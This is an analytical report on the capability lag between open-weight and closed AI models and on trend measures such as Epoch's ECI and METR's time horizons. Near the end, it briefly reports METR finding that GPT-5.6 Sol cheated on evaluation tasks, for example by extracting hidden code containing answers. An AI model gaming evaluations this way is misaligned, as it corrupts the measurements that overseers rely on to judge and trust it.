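In 2024, TIME reported an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the original GPT-4, which agrees with the 497 days in the table.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The best open-weight score was on average 7 points below the best overall score. Epoch drew one line through the record scores of all models and another through those of open-weight models, then averaged the horizontal distance between them. It counted two scores as equal if the difference was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with a model that scored one point lower. By the stricter rule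 in the table, it took more than 21 months.

The gap varies widely around the average. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap opened again when OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

For January to May 2026, Epoch found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its index. This time, for each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the record model was not significantly better. Epoch tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as level if it beat the record model in at least 5% of the recalculations. That rule is generous, and the average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's main score must be higher than the record model's.

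Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly since October. The evidence for this is thin because the four-month figure is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate, which covered almost three years and used a different method.

The lag is longer but fairly steady when measured by exact matches in the September scores. An Alibaba model was the first open-weight model to match o1, after 220 days, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was the first to match GPT-5, after 243. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.2 Pro after 217 days, or slightly more if counted to the date Moonshot published the weights. These figures are for particular models, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's averages, but they don't show the lag shrinking either.

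Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are almost the same. In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis found that leading Chinese companies had cut their lag behind American ones from more than a year to less than three months. The best Chinese model at the time was DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. But Epoch's September scores put it slightly below o1, which OpenAI had released more than five months before the update.

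### Different tests give different lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, trailed the frontier vary by a factor of almost four. The chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 2.2 months behind the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind on its own set of benchmarks. On the ECI, V4-Pro fell just short of the score that GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier.

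One reason for such differences is that developers can train their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model crossed each one an open-weight model did too. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

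The figure for private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and technical faults at those companies can lower the scores. Many benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to score high by luck. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and hosting faults alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

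Researchers have studied the lag most closely in cybersecurity, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

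The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Epoch AI found similar lags on particular skills later in the year. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. In September, Epoch found a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test with questions about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Both lags are longer than Epoch's 4-month average for general ability but about the same as the 6 months it gets when it requires a higher score, so the extra lag on these skills may be smaller than it looks.

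### Should the same tests cover every period?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for all models since 2022. They say a benchmark separates the models of its own time well, but does not do so for models that are much older or newer.

One analysis divides the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. It compares the models of each period on benchmarks from that period. In its account, one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and the others work out how to copy it. It finds that with each new period, open-weight models have taken half as long to match the first closed model of that period.

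The objection is reasonable, and yaroslavvb makes the related point that today's Artificial Analysis index is too hard to rank 2023 models reliably. The ECI partly avoids this problem because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. The claim that the lag keeps halving is weaker, because it rests on only two halvings across three periods and on a partly subjective choice of models and benchmarks.

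Matching the first model of a period is also easier than matching the current leader. DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, 130 days after their release. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, which no open-weight model matched on the ECI for another six months. Open-weight developers can therefore copy each new kind of model faster and still be about as far behind the leader.

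### What the estimates miss

Averages of past catch-ups leave out performance levels that nobody has matched yet, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. For example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reported that eleven months after OpenAI released its first o1 model, no open-weight model had matched it on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

In the September ECI scores, only Anthropic had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, almost six months after its release. Epoch's October 2025 method could measure only scores that open-weight models had already reached, so it left out leads they had not yet closed. The day-by-day method of May 2026 avoids this problem, and the change in method alone could explain some of the increase in the estimated lag from three months to four.

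*How far behind are open models* deals with the problem by assigning each lag to the date when the open-weight model caught up, so 2026 can be compared fairly with earlier years. Lags measured this way show how old the closed models are that today's best open-weight models can match. They can't show how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model, and a big advance could make that wait much longer. AISI gives the same warning about its cybersecurity finding of 4 to 7 months, which came before any open-weight model had matched the large jumps it saw from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

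A model can also match a benchmark score without being as useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, probably six, and that it does better on benchmarks than in practice. He added that the lag was shorter than before but "the months are denser now", meaning each month brings more progress. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 well below the newest leading models in a preliminary test of cyber skills. Cloutier and colleagues are more positive. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding work that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas they say nobody used R1 for valuable work despite its high scores. If they are right, the lag in usefulness has shrunk more than the lag in scores since early 2025.

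All these estimates also depend on which models companies release and which testers can score. Epoch AI notes that leading closed-model companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Mythos Preview, for example, has no score in Epoch's September data. The most advanced closed models are therefore further ahead than public scores show. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, so the true lag between the companies is longer only if the closed-model companies hold theirs back longer.

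## How frequent releases affect estimates of the pace of progress

Frequent releases can make AI progress look faster than it is, but the effect in Epoch AI's data appears to be small. Since GPT-4, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 13.6 points a year if every record-setting model counts equally, and by 12.4 if the record counts once a quarter. The choice of starting date affects the estimate much more. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024.

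### Fitting a trend

Researchers usually take the record models, plot each one's score against its release date, and fit a straight line by linear regression. On the ECI, the slope is the number of points gained per year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their logarithms fall close to a straight line, ln(H) = a + bt, where H is the time horizon, t is the release date and b is the slope. The doubling time is ln(2)/b, or about 0.693/b. For example, a slope of 1.39 per year gives a doubling time of half a year.

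### Four ways frequent releases can change the result

A regression gives every record model the same weight, however long it stayed in first place. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days and GPT-5.3 Codex for 28, but each is one point on the chart. Periods with many releases therefore have more influence on the line. If progress has sped up, a large number of recent models pulls the estimate towards the faster recent rate. The extra weight would not bias the slope if progress were perfectly steady.

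Record scores are also partly due to luck, like the score of the best of the many variants that a company tests on Arena. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. On average, the better score of two equally good models will be 0.17 doublings too high, and the best of 16 will be 0.53 too high. If the number of models rises from two to 16 over two years and the true doubling time is six months, luck will add 0.36 doublings to the four real ones, and the doubling time will appear to be 5.5 months.

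That example is rather extreme because it assumes eight times as many models. Going from 4 models to 16, which is closer to the increase in releases between 2023 and 2025, would add 0.22 doublings and give an apparent doubling time of 5.7 months.

A shrinking delay between training and release also makes progress look faster. If the delay falls from six months to two over a two-year period, the models released in those 24 months reflect 28 months of progress. A true doubling time of six months then appears to be 5.1 months. Customers do get better models sooner, but the technology is not improving any faster. The effect is limited because a company can't release a model before training it.

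Successive versions often share a base model, so they are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow, though it doesn't necessarily change the slope. Suppose 12 record-setting models come from four families of three, and the errors within each family have a correlation of 0.5. The 12 models then contain roughly as much information as six independent models, so the error bars should be about 1.4 times as wide.

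### How much difference it makes on the Epoch index

The table below shows the slope in ECI points per year, calculated from Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. One column uses each record-setting model once. The other uses the record score at the end of each quarter, so busy and quiet periods have equal weight.

| Period | Every record model | Once a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 (Mar 2023 – Jun 2026) | 13.6 | 12.4 |
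| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Mar 2023 – Jun 2024) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (Sep 2024 – Jun 2026) | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (Aug 2025 – Jun 2026) | 16.7 | 16.4 |

Counting once a quarter noticeably changes the slope only over the full period, because it gives more weight to the year in which no model beat GPT-4. In the reasoning-model era, it changes the slope by 0.2 points. Using only the last record-setting model of each half-year lowers the slope to 13.6, but leaves just four data points.

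Changing the period has a much larger effect. The higher rate since GPT-5 could still be due to chance, because it comes from eight models released over ten months, several of them closely related. The 95% margin of error is about three points either way, a range that includes 14.

Quarterly sampling corrects for the crowding of releases, but the top score still depends partly on luck. When more equally good models are tested, the highest score among them tends to be higher by chance. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the 2026 record models imply that the error in a model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With errors of that size, if the number of equally good models rose from 4 to 16 over two years, luck would add about 0.6 points a year to the slope of the trend.

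A shrinking delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it could affect estimates more. If the delay fell from six months to two over two years, a true rate of 12 points a year would look like 14. This is hard to check because companies rarely disclose when they finished training a model.

### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI got the two rates mentioned earlier by fitting one line to ten record-setting non-reasoning models, which gave 6 points a year, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, which gave 14.

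The two groups overlap in time, since five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini. Those five scored below the best reasoning model available, but including them still raises the slower rate, because the table above gives only 2.3 points a year for the overall records before o1-mini. There was also a sudden jump when OpenAI released o1-mini. The reasoning line was already nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

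The speed-up does not depend on counting every release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One way was to fill in a score for every day by drawing straight lines between the scores of successive record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

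Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used them to predict the following six months, added the next data point and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The main conclusions were the same however Epoch prepared the data. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep as the other. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

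This is good evidence that the speed-up is not just a result of crowded data. The method does not remove the effects of luck or shorter release delays, but the examples above suggest these effects are far too small to double the rate.

It is less clear how general the speed-up is. The three measures that show it mostly test programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because they can check answers automatically. WeirdML showed steady progress with no speed-up, which may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

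The date and size of the change also depend on the method. In an earlier analysis that went back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. It warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's data, in October 2024.

### Recent scores compared with the projection

Epoch's line for reasoning models ends in June 2026, so later releases can test it. Extended to 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it gives a record score of 165.3. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored 166.

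The next record was much higher. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. Epoch's trend line predicts about 168 for its release date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the trend.

The two figures may not be fully comparable. Globaia gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch's September table lists it at 126. Epoch may have revised its scores, or Globaia may have used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which the September table lists at 122. A single unusually high score could also be due to chance, so it will take more releases to show whether the trend has become steeper.

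Higher scores don't necessarily mean a model is equally good at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### METR's doubling times

METR's trend has become one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, called the trend the best benchmark available for predicting when AI will become very capable.

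*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. The model's estimated chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is its time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

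In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table below gives the doubling times before and after, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Larger set | Growth per year (larger set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
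| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 196-day figure for the larger set still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Adding models up to April 2026 hardly changed the trend since 2023, which Globaia gives as 129 days.

Frequent releases are unlikely to explain differences this large. Even if luck and shorter release delays both had the full effect in the examples above, they would reduce a true doubling time of 6 months to 4.8 months. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the estimated doubling time. Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate since 2023 by 20%, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose.

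Like Epoch, METR fits its trend to models that set a record when they came out. Of the 14 models it retested for the larger set, 11 had set records. But METR can count a record only if it has tested the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases because its capacity is limited. In May 2026 it had not published results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Testing fewer models reduces the effect of luck but can leave real records out of the trend.

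### How reliable the time horizons are

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the doubling time. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long. METR (2026) then tried other reasonable methods on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced that horizon to just over 7 hours. Changing the shape of the success curve reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

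Surprisingly, failures on very easy tasks can inflate a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

Such errors have less effect on the doubling time. Going from GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes to 12 hours takes almost eight doublings, and cutting the 12-hour horizon by 35% removes only about 0.6 of a doubling. An error that overstates every horizon by the same proportion does not change the doubling time.

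An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones. METR would then underestimate recent models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

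The shape of the trend is also disputed. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits all the models and the trend together, and argues that the data can't settle which shape is right, though it accepts METR's main finding. The choice of shape matters most for forecasts, because curves that nearly match over the past can soon diverge.

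By 2026 the best models were also too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used in the spring, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. It cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer.

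METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

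### Evidence from unreleased models

Estimates of progress that include a company's unreleased models depend less on what it chooses to release. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's released and unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR found that their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

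The pace of gains in the public record scores increased much less, from about 14 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 to 16.7 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

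Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is still useful because it includes models that no public scoreboard covers, but it applies to only one company and mostly to tasks with clear answers.
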